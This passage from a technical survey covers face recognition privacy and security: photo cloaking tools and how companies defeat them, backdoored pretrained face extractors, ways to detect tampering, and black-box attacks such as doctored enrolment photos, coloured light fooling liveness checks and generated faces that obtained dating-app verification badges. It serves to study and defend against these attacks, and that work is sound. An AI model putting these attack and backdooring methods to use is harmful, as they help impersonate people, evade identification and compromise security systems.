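Here f is the surrogate extractor, v measures how visible the change is, and ρ is the maximum allowed value of v. This resembles feature collision, except that feature collision targets a single photograph. Ana wants the company to misidentify every future picture of her, so she has to cloak every photo she posts.

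The person in t doesn't have to be in the company's gallery, because once Ana's stored embeddings have moved, some stranger will usually be closer to her real face than her own cloaked pictures are. Cloaking works better when the company tracks more people. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, cloaks succeeded 68% of the time when the company's model covered two people and over 99% when it covered more than six.

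Cloaks computed on an ordinary surrogate moved embeddings much less in a different extractor than in the surrogate itself. Shan and colleagues therefore retrained their surrogates on adversarially altered images, because a change large enough to mislead a retrained extractor tends to mislead others too.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) instead pushes each photo's embedding away from its original position without aiming for a particular target. It does this on four surrogate models at once and includes face detection and alignment in the calculation. The change must also work after blurring, which favours smooth patterns over fine noise. *LowKey* penalises visible differences rather than setting a fixed limit on them, but its cloaks still leave spots and altered textures on the skin.

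### What the developers measured

Shan and colleagues tested cloaks against a company that trained a new final layer on a frozen extractor, using photographs of public figures. They reported complete protection when the user and the company had the same extractor. When the extractors differed, cloaks made with the retrained surrogates succeeded at least 95% of the time.

The researchers also tested cloaking on three commercial services, using photographs of one of their team. They uploaded 50 cloaked photographs and then searched with 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary cloaks protected the team member in every search on Microsoft's Azure service, 34% of searches on Amazon's Rekognition and none on Face++. Cloaks made with a retrained surrogate model protected them in every search on all three.

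Cherepanova and colleagues got much worse results for Fawkes, even at its strongest setting. They cloaked the gallery pictures of 100 of the 530 celebrities in FaceScrub, a standard collection of face photos, and searched with other pictures of the same people. For Rekognition, they also added photos of strangers to the gallery. The table shows how often each service found the right person.

| Service and results counted | Unaltered gallery pictures | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
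|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, first result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, first 50 results | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The two groups may disagree about Fawkes partly because they defined success differently. Suppose Ben's street photograph of Ana has a cosine of 0.30 with her cloaked picture and at most 0.25 with any stranger's. A service with a threshold of 0.35 reports no match, so the cloak seems to work, but a service that ranks the gallery still puts Ana first. Shan and colleagues tested something close to the first case, using a 50-picture gallery. A police officer looking through a list of candidates is in the second. A cloak that lowers the cosine to 0.10 would work in both cases.

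LowKey did less well on full-size photographs. In a test with ten people, Rekognition listed the right person among the first 50 results in 32.5% of searches, even with the strongest cloak. Fainter cloaks also protected much less. In the main test, a modest increase in the penalty for visible changes raised Rekognition's top-50 success rate from 2.4% to 17.2%.

### The company moves second

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that cloaking can't protect people for long because they have to act before the company does. Once the company has copied one of Ana's photographs, she can't change the cloak on it, and she can't check whether it works because the company's model is hidden. The company can then choose any extractor that exists now or appears later. It has time to wait for a better one, because faces change slowly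 enough for a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 to recognise them at 30.

The cloak therefore has to work on every extractor the company might ever use, and its chance of doing so can fall quickly as the number of extractors grows. To take an invented figure, if a cloak had an 80% chance of fooling each new extractor, independently of the others, its chance of fooling all five of five extractors would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and its chance of fooling all ten of ten would be about 11%. A better cloak invented in the meantime would help only with pictures Ana hasn't posted yet, and the company can ignore those and keep the old ones.

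Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on more than 50,000 FaceScrub photographs of the same 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, a different celebrity stood in for Ana. The company had collected about 70% of that person's pictures. The researchers cloaked all of these and searched with the rest. The company named the person in the stored picture whose embedding was closest to that of the search picture.

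In the first experiment, the company adapted to the cloaks. With an undefended extractor called WebFace, it misidentified 8% of the pictures of people who hadn't cloaked their photos and between 55% and 77% of the pictures of those who had, depending on the tool. The researchers then ran the public tools on photos of other people (150 people for LowKey and 50 for version 1.0 of Fawkes) and trained WebFace further on the originals and the cloaked copies. After this training, the error rate for people who cloaked was no higher than for the average person.

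The company needs only a copy of each tool to adapt in this way, and doesn't have to understand how the tools work. It can easily get copies because the developers want the public to use them. The company therefore benefits both from Ana's method being public and from its own model being secret. It could also use the tools to build a detector for cloaked pictures and discard the ones it finds. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained such a detector on photographs of 25 people, and it caught 99.8% of the cloaked pictures of 20 others.

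In the second experiment, the company knew nothing about cloaking and changed only its extractor. The table lists seven extractors in order of the date everything needed to build them became public. "Yes" means the cloak raised the error rate substantially.

| Extractor, oldest first | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | no | yes | yes |
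| WebFace | yes (surrogate) | yes | yes |
| VGG-Face | no | yes | yes |
| Celeb1M | no | yes, 100% error (surrogate) | yes |
| ArcFace | no | yes | yes |
| MagFace | no | no | yes |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | no | no | little, 16% error |

The original Fawkes worked only on its own surrogate. Version 1.0 worked on more extractors, but people who had already posted pictures with the old version couldn't recover their privacy by switching. The new cloak alone raised Celeb1M's error rate to 100%, but the rate was only 6% when half of a person's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one. Recognition depends on the closest stored picture, so the weakly cloaked half was enough to identify the person.

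### How far the argument holds

The table is limited evidence that cloaks stop working over time, because MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. These failures show that cloaks didn't transfer to different kinds of extractor, not that age made them less effective. CLIP is also an unusual case. OpenAI trained it to match pictures with captions, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted it to faces themselves and knew of no face recognition system built on it. LowKey still roughly doubled the adapted model's error rate, from about 8% to 16%, but that is poor protection.

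Their test on photographs of objects gives better evidence of how well alterations work against later models. They altered pictures so that four classifiers available in 2015 never had the right label among their top five predictions. A model from December 2015 had the right label in its top five for 36% of the altered pictures, and one from October 2020 did for 86%, compared with 97% of unaltered pictures. Some models from 2019 did worse than one from 2018, but a company can choose the best model available, so the argument doesn't require steady improvement.

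A service can change extractors without becoming less accurate for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used a more robust extractor only when MagFace found no close match. Fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures needed the second extractor, and the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone. However, the company must have kept the photographs, because it can't compute new embeddings from the old embeddings. A rule that made it delete the pictures would therefore protect Ana against a change of extractor, which a cloak can't do.

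Some test conditions favoured the company, because only one person cloaked at a time and the photographs came from curated collections. Other conditions favoured the user. The pictures were already cropped and aligned, so the cloaks didn't have to work with an unknown detector, and the researchers counted a person as identified only if they were the first result, although the police might accept a list of 50. The results were similar on a second collection, PubFig, with 150 celebrities.

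The user also had no uncloaked pictures online, which is rare. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered picture could greatly reduce the protection. Shan and colleagues had already reported that protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a person's pictures were uncloaked. They suggested opening a second account with pictures of someone else, altered to have embeddings like those of the user's real pictures. This kept protection above 87% while less than 31% of the user's pictures were uncloaked, but the user had to know the company's extractor. A company could avoid both kinds of altered picture by using only pictures posted before the tools existed.

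Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a better tool might get around the problem of acting first by making each user's cloak depend on a secret random choice, something like a cryptographic key. A company then couldn't learn to resist the cloak by running the tool on other people's photographs. Nobody had designed such a cloak when they wrote, and they point out that it could still fail on a new extractor.

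Shan and colleagues, who developed Fawkes, had already written that they were "under no illusion" that it was future-proof, but they expected cloaks to improve along with recognition services. The experiment with two versions of Fawkes shows why better cloaks don't help people whose pictures a company has already copied. Cherepanova and colleagues, who developed LowKey, had also warned that systems built specifically to be robust might defeat it, and they advised users to remain cautious about what they post.

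Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, accept that the protection these tools give may be temporary, but argue that people with little power can still benefit from cover, delay, deniability and a visible form of protest. Delay could help someone who needs to stay unidentified for a few months much more than someone hiding from a stalker for ten years. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry mainly about people who post photographs only because they trust the cloak. Those people end up worse off. Someone who would have posted the pictures anyway loses little, unless the cloak itself attracts attention.

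### Tests on newer tools and extractors

Lagogiannis and colleagues retested both older tools by comparing each photograph with its own cloaked copy. ArcFace still matched 97% of the pairs after LowKey and 86% after the strongest setting of Fawkes. FaceNet matched about half in each case. This is a harsh test for the tools because both pictures have the same pose, lighting and expression. It doesn't contradict LowKey's success at keeping people out of ranked search results.

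Their own tool, AuraMask, combines a cloak with a visible effect resembling an Instagram filter. With one black-and-white filter, ArcFace matched only 1.1% of the pairs, VGGFace 7.7% and FaceNet 9.6%. They had trained the filter on ArcFace and VGGFace but not on FaceNet. These strong filters can distort noses and add ghostly shapes. The 630 people who judged whether AuraMask's pictures were acceptable saw weaker versions, trained only on ArcFace. With the weaker black-and-white filter, FaceNet still matched 87% of pairs.

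A company could also counter AuraMask without retraining anything. Protection fell when both photographs had the same filter, so the company could apply that filter to Ben's street picture before searching. Lagogiannis and colleagues suggest that users choose among many filters, and protection did fall less when the two photographs had different filters. But the researchers made only 80 filters, and each takes a few seconds to apply. A company could therefore try them all, though this would produce more false matches.

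In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) present FaceCloak, which makes one reusable cloak per person. It generates eight artificial pictures from a single photograph and finds one pattern that works on all of them. The user can then add the pattern to any picture with almost no computation. In tests with 500 people each, FaceCloak prevented a correct first result in 81% to 88% of searches, averaged over six extractors. However, they searched with the cloaked pictures in a gallery of unaltered ones, the reverse of Ana's situation. They also didn't test FaceCloak against a commercial service or a company that trained on the cloaks.

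Many published success rates are too high because the methods were tested on unaligned faces. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined thirteen methods in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. Of those published after 2021 whose evaluation code they could read, none aligned the face first. Many shrank the whole photograph to the size the extractor expects. A working system crops and aligns the face, which resamples the pixels differently and can ruin a finely tuned pattern. LowKey's developers had allowed for alignment in 2021, but later researchers mostly dropped the practice.

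Parlayıcı and colleagues tested cloaked photographs on three newer InsightFace extractors that they hadn't used as surrogates. They compared a standard transfer attack with their own, which concentrates the changes on the face. The table shows how often a cloaked photograph no longer matched its original, at thresholds where 1% of pairs of strangers wrongly matched.

| Cloak | Whole photograph | Aligned face | Aligned face, cloak designed for alignment |
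|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Attack concentrated on the face | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

So cloaks can still work on recent extractors, at least when the company does nothing to resist them. The 83.9% is an average, and the improvement from designing for alignment varied between extractors. The test made it hard for cloaks to succeed, because it used permissive thresholds and compared each picture with its own original. Parlayıcı and colleagues didn't retest Fawkes or LowKey on these extractors.

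Cloaks that worked well in the laboratory were also less effective against commercial services. Two that succeeded 100% and 72% of the time on whole photographs protected only 18% and 8% of pictures on Rekognition. Designing the cloaks to account for alignment raised protection on Face++ by 27 percentage points for one attack and 43 for the other. Parlayıcı and colleagues didn't test whether the new cloaks still work when a company trains its extractor on them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated both Fawkes and LowKey with that kind of training.

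## Experiments with tampered pretrained weights

So far, hidden weights have mostly hindered the attacker, but they hinder the buyer when the attacker is the supplier or someone who altered the file in transit. This attacker has had full access to the weights and doesn't need to tamper with the rest of the system. Ana's employer runs its extractor as a compiled library, so it can only observe the extractor's outputs.

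### A model that fails for chosen people

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) altered FaceNet in two ways. One change hid a chosen person, so the model no longer matched two photographs of them. The other merged two chosen people, so the model accepted photographs of one as photographs of the other. The person's ordinary face triggers the failure, so nobody has to wear anything or edit a picture.

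The attacker needed the weights of a public model and some photographs of the people concerned, but no further training and almost no computing time. In the researchers' scenario, the attacker downloads a public model, alters it and uploads it as an improved version, without needing access to the buyer's system or having to know who is in the gallery.

The table gives percentages for two versions of FaceNet trained on different sets of photographs. SLLFW is a harder version of the LFW test in which the pairs of different people look alike. The accuracy figures are for people the attacker didn't target.

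| Training photographs, test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after hiding one person | Hidden person not matched | Accuracy after merging two people | Merged people matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35 | 99.32 | 97.41 | 99.30 | 94.82 |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30 | 98.33 | 97.67 | 98.33 | 89.73 |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85 | 94.69 | 99.48 | 94.66 | 77.48 |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75 | 92.68 | 99.53 | 92.74 | 67.52 |

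Merging worked even on people who don't resemble each other. After one such change, the model matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson in 98.47% of comparisons. Zehavi and colleagues also hid ten celebrities in a single model, one after another. For each of the ten, the model failed to match photos of the same celebrity at least 96% of the time, and its accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%.

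The SLLFW test led to a stricter threshold than the LFW test, which made merging succeed 17 to 22 percentage points less often and hiding succeed slightly more often. A buyer who uses the model to control a door can therefore make impersonation harder by choosing a strict threshold, without seeing the weights. A camera that looks for wanted people would need a lenient threshold, but even at the LFW threshold the hidden person went unrecognized about 97% of the time.

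### Why an accuracy test misses one person

Suppose a benchmark contains 5,000 people, including Ana, with one same-person and one different-person comparison for each. An untampered model with 99.35% accuracy gets 65 of the 10,000 comparisons wrong. If someone has tampered with the weights to hide Ana, the model also gets her same-person comparison wrong, which raises the total to 66 errors and lowers the accuracy to 99.34%.

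The standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 comparisons is about 0.08 percentage points, eight times the change of 0.01 points. Adding more people to the benchmark makes the change even harder to detect, because each person accounts for a smaller share of the comparisons. In a collection with as many people as CASIA-WebFace (10,575), one person accounts for less than 0.01% of the same-person comparisons if everyone has equally many.

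A merged pair is even harder to find. The 5,000 people form 12,497,500 possible pairs, so if Ben is also in the benchmark, 5,000 randomly chosen pairs have about a one in 2,500 chance of including Ana paired with Ben. Neither is likely to be in a public benchmark, since these mostly contain celebrities.

The buyer would do better to look at each person's results separately. If Ana's employer has five photographs of each of 1,000 employees, it can make ten same-person comparisons for each employee, or 10,000 in total. The average would still look normal, but an employee who failed nearly all ten would stand out. A police force could do the same for everyone on its watch list. The check needs only scores, and it's worth doing even if the supplier is honest, because an untampered model may also work badly for some people.

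Comparing all the employees with one another could reveal two who match, but it would not find every merged pair. If Ben doesn't work there, the company has no photograph of him to test.

Other parts of a face recognition system need checking as well as the extractor. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied complete systems with separate networks for finding the face, checking that it belongs to a live person and extracting the embedding. Across 20 configurations and 15 attack scenarios, they found that a backdoor in any one of the three networks could compromise the system. In their main scenario, an insider enrols while wearing a particular pattern, and anyone who later wears it passes as the insider. A company that tests its extractor only on faces that are already cropped would miss a backdoor in the face detector.

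### What survives the buyer's own training

Many buyers train their own model on top of a purchased extractor, which might accidentally remove a backdoor. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the case where the buyer keeps the extractor frozen and trains only a small classifier on its embeddings. The attacker had the weights of a clean extractor, about 25,000 face photographs and ten pictures from the category the backdoor was meant to produce, but knew nothing about the buyer's data or classifier. Thickened eyebrows, drawn digitally on the photographs, triggered the backdoor.

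The buyer's classifiers sorted faces by race, expression or age group. All figures are in per cent.

| Extractor's training photographs | Buyer's task | Accuracy with clean extractor | Accuracy with tampered extractor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI_CROP | Race | 76.3 | 76.9 | 99.8 |
| WIKI_CROP | Expression | 66.2 | 66.7 | 99.1 |
| WIKI_CROP | Age group | 63.6 | 62.3 | 99.9 |
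| FairFace | Race | 79.7 | 76.5 | 99.4 |
| FairFace | Expression | 71.5 | 65.5 | 97.5 |
| FairFace | Age group | 65.7 | 65.1 | 99.3 |

The buyer's training did nothing to remove the backdoor. In one case, accuracy fell by a large amount, six percentage points, but a buyer would notice the drop only if it had the clean extractor for comparison.

None of these tasks is face recognition. Chen and colleagues came closer with a search test on VGGFace2 photographs of about 90 people, where the attacker wanted the results to include someone from a chosen group. With the trigger, the tampered extractor ranked a member of that group first in 56% of searches, compared with 12% for the clean extractor, and in the top five in 94%, compared with 49%. The tampering also reduced the share of ordinary searches that ranked the right person first from 51% to 44%. Commercial extractors are far more accurate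 than this, so the test is limited evidence about the products a company would buy.

Voth et al. (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that backdoors that work in classifiers with a fixed list of people perform poorly in systems that compare new faces, as Ana's door does. They designed a training method for such systems. Results from fixed-list classifiers may therefore also overstate how well the older backdoors would work at a door.

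Retraining the whole network is more effective than training a classifier on top, at least against ordinary backdoors. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) includes a test on a network that recognised 500 people. The backdoor's success rate fell from 83% to 3% after further training, and to 11% when the researchers instead removed little-used parts of the network. They thought the network lost the backdoor more easily because the data set had only 14 photographs of each person.

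More recent attacks are harder to erase. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* that further training easily removes most earlier backdoors from general-purpose pretrained models. After such training, their own backdoor still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on most of the six tasks tested.

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) also let the buyer retrain every layer, using clean data from a different source than the attacker's. On aerial photographs, their trigger changed the model's answer to the attacker's choice for 87% of eligible images, compared with 18% for the best earlier targeted attack. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, the difference was smaller, 72% against 63%. Of the seven defences they tried, six either didn't reliably remove the backdoor without making the model much less accurate, or failed once the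 buyer retrained the model again. The seventh worked on only one family of models.

The attacker in Jin and colleagues' experiments had to anticipate the buyer's task and collect similar data. The experiments didn't include faces, but both requirements might be easy to meet for a face extractor, because the attacker already knows what the buyer will use it for.

A buyer with a compiled library usually can't retrain the extractor. The buyer can train a classifier on the embeddings if the library provides them in a usable form, but the eyebrow backdoor survived every time this was done. Hidden weights therefore prevent the buyer from retraining the extractor to remove a backdoor, as well as from inspecting it.

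### Detection with the weights

Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored versions of FaceNet. In each backdoored network, a digital trigger made one particular person pass as another. They used 18 of the clean networks to train a detector on what clean weights normally look like, then tested it on the other 12 and all 22 backdoored ones. The detector rated every backdoored network as more unusual than every clean one, so a suitable threshold would have separated them without error.

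Catching all 22 tampered networks is an excellent result, but the sample is small. Even a detector that missed about one tampered network in eight would have a 5% chance of doing the same. The test also favoured the detector, because all the networks started from the same public weights and the researchers knew which layers the further training had changed. Unnervik and Marcel point out that a real inspector might have to examine several layers.

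The inspector also needs the clean part of the training data and enough computing power to train a set of reference networks. A supplier that keeps its weights secret is unlikely to share its training photographs, and a dishonest supplier could provide photographs it never used for training.

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, looked for everyday accessories, such as hats and sunglasses, that would make a network name the wrong person. Their method uses gradients to estimate what a trigger would look like, then searches a collection of accessory pictures for the closest working match. It requires the weights and a set of ordinary photographs (they used 200), but not the training data.

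On 10 clean and 10 poisoned networks, the method had a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 50%. (Ten networks can't give exactly 94%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.) The researchers think the false alarms came from accessories that fool clean networks by accident. A buyer might want to know about those accessories too, but the false alarms make the method a poor test of a supplier's honesty. If one model in 100 on the market were tampered with, only about one alarm in 54 would come from a tampered model.

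The same study gives a rare direct comparison of searching for triggers with and without the weights. The search with the weights used gradients, while the search without them pasted every accessory onto photographs in many positions and sizes and checked the network's outputs. For 50 networks with a single accessory as the trigger, the right kind and colour of accessory was among the top five candidates 74% of the time with gradients and 56% without. When the trigger was a combination of two accessories, the difference was larger. In 80% of cases, the gradient search found a combination that fooled the network at least 80% of the time, compared with 10% of cases for the outputs-only search. The weights therefore helped moderately with single accessories and much more with combinations, which are too numerous to try one by one.

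### Detection from outputs alone

A buyer without the weights can compare the suspect extractor with another one. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) ran each photograph through two extractors. They converted one embedding into the other's format, using a conversion learned from unlabelled faces, and flagged the photograph if the two embeddings disagreed. Neither extractor has to be clean, as long as they don't contain the same backdoor.

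The experiments tested 29 backdoored FaceNets, paired with a clean FaceNet, another backdoored one or a model from InsightFace. The table shows unweighted averages over ten combinations of models and triggers. The last column applies the rates to 1,000 employees arriving at Ana's office.

| Ordinary photographs flagged | Triggered photographs missed, average | Triggered photographs missed, range | Honest employees stopped per 1,000 |
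|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% | 14% to 91% | 1 |
| 1% | 22% | 1% to 49% | 10 |
| 5% | 4% | 0% to 13% | 50 |

A company could tolerate ten extra identity checks each morning more easily than fifty, but with only ten it would miss about a fifth of the triggered photographs. The method also needs embeddings, which Rekognition doesn't return. A compiled library may use a secret format for them, although the conversion might still work if that format is a plain list of numbers.

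*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that examines the whole model before use instead of checking each photograph. The detector needs a few clean images, the model's score for each possible label and a general description of the kinds of trigger to look for. It searches for a trigger that works on almost every image. It perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones in seven of eight sets of tests on 2,000 image classifiers from a public competition. The exception was handwritten digits with patch triggers, where some patches were large enough to cover the digit.

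The outputs-only search did better than three established detectors that use the weights or a set of reference models. Popovic and colleagues blame the other detectors' assumptions about what backdoors look like, and don't conclude that the weights are useless. Anyone with the weights could also run the outputs-only search. None of these classifiers recognised faces. An extractor has no list of labels to search, so a buyer would have to adapt the method to its gallery and repeat the search for each enrolled person.

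| Detector | Access to suspect model | Other requirements | Tested on | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnervik and Marcel | Weights | Clean training data, reference networks | 12 clean and 22 backdoored face networks | None at the best threshold |
| Raj and colleagues | Weights | Ordinary photographs, pictures of accessories | 10 clean and 10 backdoored face networks | 6% missed, 50% false alarms |
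| Unnervik and colleagues | Embeddings | A second extractor, unlabelled faces | Photographs shown to 29 backdoored face networks | 22% missed at 1% false alarms |
| Popovic and colleagues | Scores for each label | A few clean images, types of trigger | 2,000 classifiers, no faces | None in most tests |

The error rates can't be compared across levels of access, because the researchers tested different networks and triggers, and one method classifies photographs while the others classify models. Some tampering is also designed to escape detection, so actual error rates may be higher.

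In Chen and colleagues' tests, one detector caught 4,557 of 4,558 photographs with altered eyebrows, but it also flagged 96% of ordinary photographs. When they limited false alarms to 5%, it caught only 31% of the altered photographs. Another detector, which examines the model itself, flagged every tampered extractor but also more than half of the clean ones. So having the weights doesn't guarantee detection, even outside the narrow classes of model that the undetectability theorems cover.

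Buyers can also screen the photographs rather than the extractor. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) had five vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, vote on whether a photograph contained a trigger. They report 100% accuracy in detecting and correcting poisoned images. This screening would not work against Zehavi and colleagues' attack, because the photographs in it are ordinary.

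### What signatures and records can add

A digital signature lets the buyer check that a file is exactly the one the signer released. This would reveal any change made to an extractor between the supplier and the buyer, however well hidden. It does not protect against a dishonest supplier, who can sign a tampered file as easily as a clean one. It also does not help a buyer who accepts a stranger's signature on an "improved" version of a public model.

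The model-sharing platform Hugging Face offers signing and automated scans, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that few people use signing and that no standard check works across platforms. It adds that safer file formats can prevent a model file from running hostile code when opened, but do not affect what the model has learned. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), people share language models in one common format without signatures or any record of who built or handled them. Both works concern generative AI, and practice among face recognition suppliers may differ.

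The signature should cover the whole package. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) points out that an attacker can tamper with the software around an image generator and leave the weights identical to the official release. A signed compiled library would cover both the software and the weights.

A record of where the model came from can make output tests more informative. If the supplier names the public model it started from, the buyer can run both models on its own gallery. If the public model matches two photographs of a wanted person and the supplier's supposedly better version repeatedly fails to, the buyer can ask the supplier why, even though it can't read the weights.

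A second extractor from an unrelated supplier can serve the same purpose during daily use. A door could require both models to accept a face, so an attacker would have to merge the same two people in both. If each model wrongly rejected 2% of employees, and their errors were independent, the door would wrongly reject about 4%. A watch-list camera would need the opposite rule, raising an alarm when either model finds a match. This would nearly double the false alarms if they were rare and independent. Neither arrangement helps if both suppliers built on the same tampered public model, so a buyer has reason to ask which public model each supplier used, even if the supplier won't disclose the weights.

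## Attacks on face recognition in use

Like real attackers, researchers who attack a commercial service never see its weights. Their attacks must also work against the whole system, including any face detector and quality checks, not just the extractor.

Early attacks relied on the model's weights. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues used gradients to design patterned glasses that fooled face recognition models. According to *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025), they kept the pattern smooth and limited it to colours a printer could reproduce. More recent studies report high success rates against commercial services without access to the weights, though their definitions of success vary widely.

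### Generated faces on Amazon's service

Kim and colleagues wanted to create pictures that Amazon's CompareFaces service would match to a chosen target but that people would take for somebody else. If the target was a woman, for instance, the picture might show a man. They had public extractors and networks that turn embeddings back into pictures, but knew nothing about Amazon's weights.

Kim and colleagues first generated 100 reference faces that together covered much of the variation among, for example, men's faces. They then used CompareFaces to score the target against each one. The 100 scores work like coordinates, and the researchers used them to blend the reference faces into a new face close to the target. Because the reference faces partly resemble one another, the researchers also needed a score for every pair. That takes 4,950 comparisons if each pair needs only one, and an attacker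 can reuse the results for every later target.

Why are 100 faces enough? Suppose embeddings have d numbers and the target's embedding points in a random direction. The closest blend of k reference faces then has a typical cosine with the target of

√(k/d) = √(100/512) ≈ 0.44

This is above the usual threshold of about 0.34, which would require only 60 reference faces. A threshold of 0.5 would require 128. These figures are only a guide, because Amazon's embeddings may not be 512 numbers long.

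Kim and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if CompareFaces matched the picture to the target and Amazon's classifier assigned it the intended gender. They used two thresholds, Amazon's default of 80 and the 99 it recommends for law enforcement. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with one of their two picture generators.

| Target photographs, generated face | No queries, threshold 80 | 100 queries per target, threshold 80 | No queries, threshold 99 | 100 queries per target, threshold 99 |
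|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, male | 48.0 | 91.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| LFW, female | 23.8 | 86.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| FairFace, male | 0.01 | 93.9 | 0 | 13.7 |
| FairFace, female | 0 | 91.0 | 0 | 12.3 |

At the default threshold, the queries made a large difference. The stricter threshold stopped most attempts, but how many depended on the photographs. On a third collection, CelebA-HQ, the attack succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts at a threshold of 80 and 9% to 41% at 99. (Those rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 targets.)

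This attack suits services that compare an uploaded picture with a live face. Kim and colleagues turned their own selfies into profile pictures of people who looked different, such as someone of another gender, and registered them on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They then took each app's live face check as themselves and received verification badges, though the attack worked only partially on Tinder. Bumble and Badoo are known to use Rekognition, while Tinder's supplier is unconfirmed. The attack would not get Ben through Ana's door directly, because he would have to hold a picture up to the camera.

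The attacker chooses all 100 reference faces in advance, so a supplier looking for pictures that change slightly from one query to the next would miss the attack, but it might notice the same 100 faces recurring. Kim and colleagues suggest adding noise to the scores or returning only decisions, though they warn that withholding scores might conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. They also trained a model from scratch to work with a stricter threshold, which reduced the attack's success by more than 80%. Raising the threshold of an existing model would reject too many genuine users.

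### A doctored enrolment photograph

Huang et al. studied an attack with an accomplice inside the company. Suppose Ben persuades an employee, Carl, to submit a new enrolment photograph that matches both of them. Ben can then enter as Carl, and Carl can still use the door. Both show their real faces to the camera, so neither has to deceive the door's liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present.

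Huang et al. trained a network called AdvFaceGAN to make such pictures, using public face models as surrogates. They tested it on services from Aliyun, Tencent and Face++ with 10 attackers' faces and 100 employees' faces from LFW, for a total of 1,000 attacker-employee pairs. They made the pictures without querying these services. The first three columns of results use the thresholds at which each supplier expects one in 10,000 pairs of strangers to match. The last column uses a looser threshold, with an expected rate of one in 1,000.

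| Service | Strict threshold | Matches the employee | Matches both people | Matches both people, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 69 | 79.3% | 62.1% | 89.6% |
| Tencent | 50 | 76.5% | 58.4% | 80.3% |
| Face++ | 69.1 | 89.8% | 68.3% | 84.4% |

These rates would probably be lower in a real office. The test set seems to have contained only one photograph per person, so the services compared each doctored picture with the same photographs used to make it, whereas a door camera would take new ones. In one example from Huang et al., a different photograph of the attacker still scored 70 against the doctored picture, just above Aliyun's default search threshold of 67.87.

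The method also edits the attacker's photograph rather than the employee's. Huang et al. measured how natural the edited photograph looked by comparing it with the original. An administrator who knows Carl might still ask why he has submitted a photograph of Ben.

Other attacks did much worse on the same services. C&W, a well-known method, always succeeded against three models whose weights were available, but on the commercial services it matched the employee in at most 2.7% of attempts at the strict thresholds. SiblingAttack succeeded in 82% to 92%, slightly more than AdvFaceGAN, but its pictures matched both people much less often. Hidden weights therefore stopped C&W almost completely but hardly hindered another attack.

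### Printed photographs under coloured light

The extractor will correctly recognise a photograph of Ana as Ana, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to make the extractor confuse two people. The attacker only has to make the liveness check accept the photograph as a living face. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* by shining coloured light on printed portraits, an attack they call AdvColor.

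They chose the colours using only the accept-or-reject decisions of an open anti-spoofing model, a network that distinguishes live faces from prints and screens. In simulation, finding a colour that still worked when the angle and brightness changed took an average of 24,315 queries per image. But many searches ended in similar colours, so an attacker could reuse one. The light and tripod cost less than $38.

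Without coloured light, only 7% of the printed photographs passed the anti-spoofing model as live. With coloured light, 96% passed in the best position, and the attack's overall success rate was 88% once the researchers added a quality check and a face matcher. A single purple light gave an overall rate of 87%, which fell to 42% when the camera viewed the print from 30 degrees to one side.

All of these figures come from a system Cao and colleagues assembled from openly available models. They also tested 500 photographs, taken under random colours and from random positions, on anti-spoofing products from two unnamed companies. One product accepted 53 of the photographs (10.6%) as live, and the other accepted 16 (3.2%). If these products accept ordinary prints about as often as the open model did, the coloured light may have had little or no effect.

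The researchers couldn't make enough queries to choose colours for each commercial product, so the test wasn't a fair trial of the full attack, though a real attacker might have the same problem. The first company's rules also required the picture to include the area around the face, which revealed the edges of the paper. The second company's system often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before they reached the anti-spoofing model.

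### Why the results are hard to repeat

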